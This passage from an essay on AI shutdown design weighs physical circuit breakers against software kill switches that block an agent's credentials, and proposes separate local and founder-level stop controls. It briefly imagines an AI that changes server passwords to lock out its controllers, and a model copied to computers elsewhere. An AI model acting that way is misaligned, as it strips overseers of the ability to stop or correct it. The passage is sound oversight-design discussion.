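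The emergency switch should also be out of the model's reach. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, opens by imagining a system that changes the passwords on its servers and locks out its controllers. This example is a good argument against relying on a software switch, but a much weaker one against a circuit breaker on the wall.

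Software switches can still deal with smaller problems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's entire account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. It would help if an agent were misbehaving inside a customer's own systems, but not if someone had copied the model to computers elsewhere.

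Separate controls would let local staff shut down one model or one building immediately, and let the founders withdraw permission from the whole project more slowly. A single switch for both jobs would be either too easy or too hard to use. If any engineer could stop the whole project indefinitely, so could a spy or a government with a grievance. Requiring six founders to approve every stop would give a runaway system time to do a great deal of damage before they all responded. The local control should not shut down every model at once, because the partners may be using some of them to defend their networks against the one that has gone wrong.
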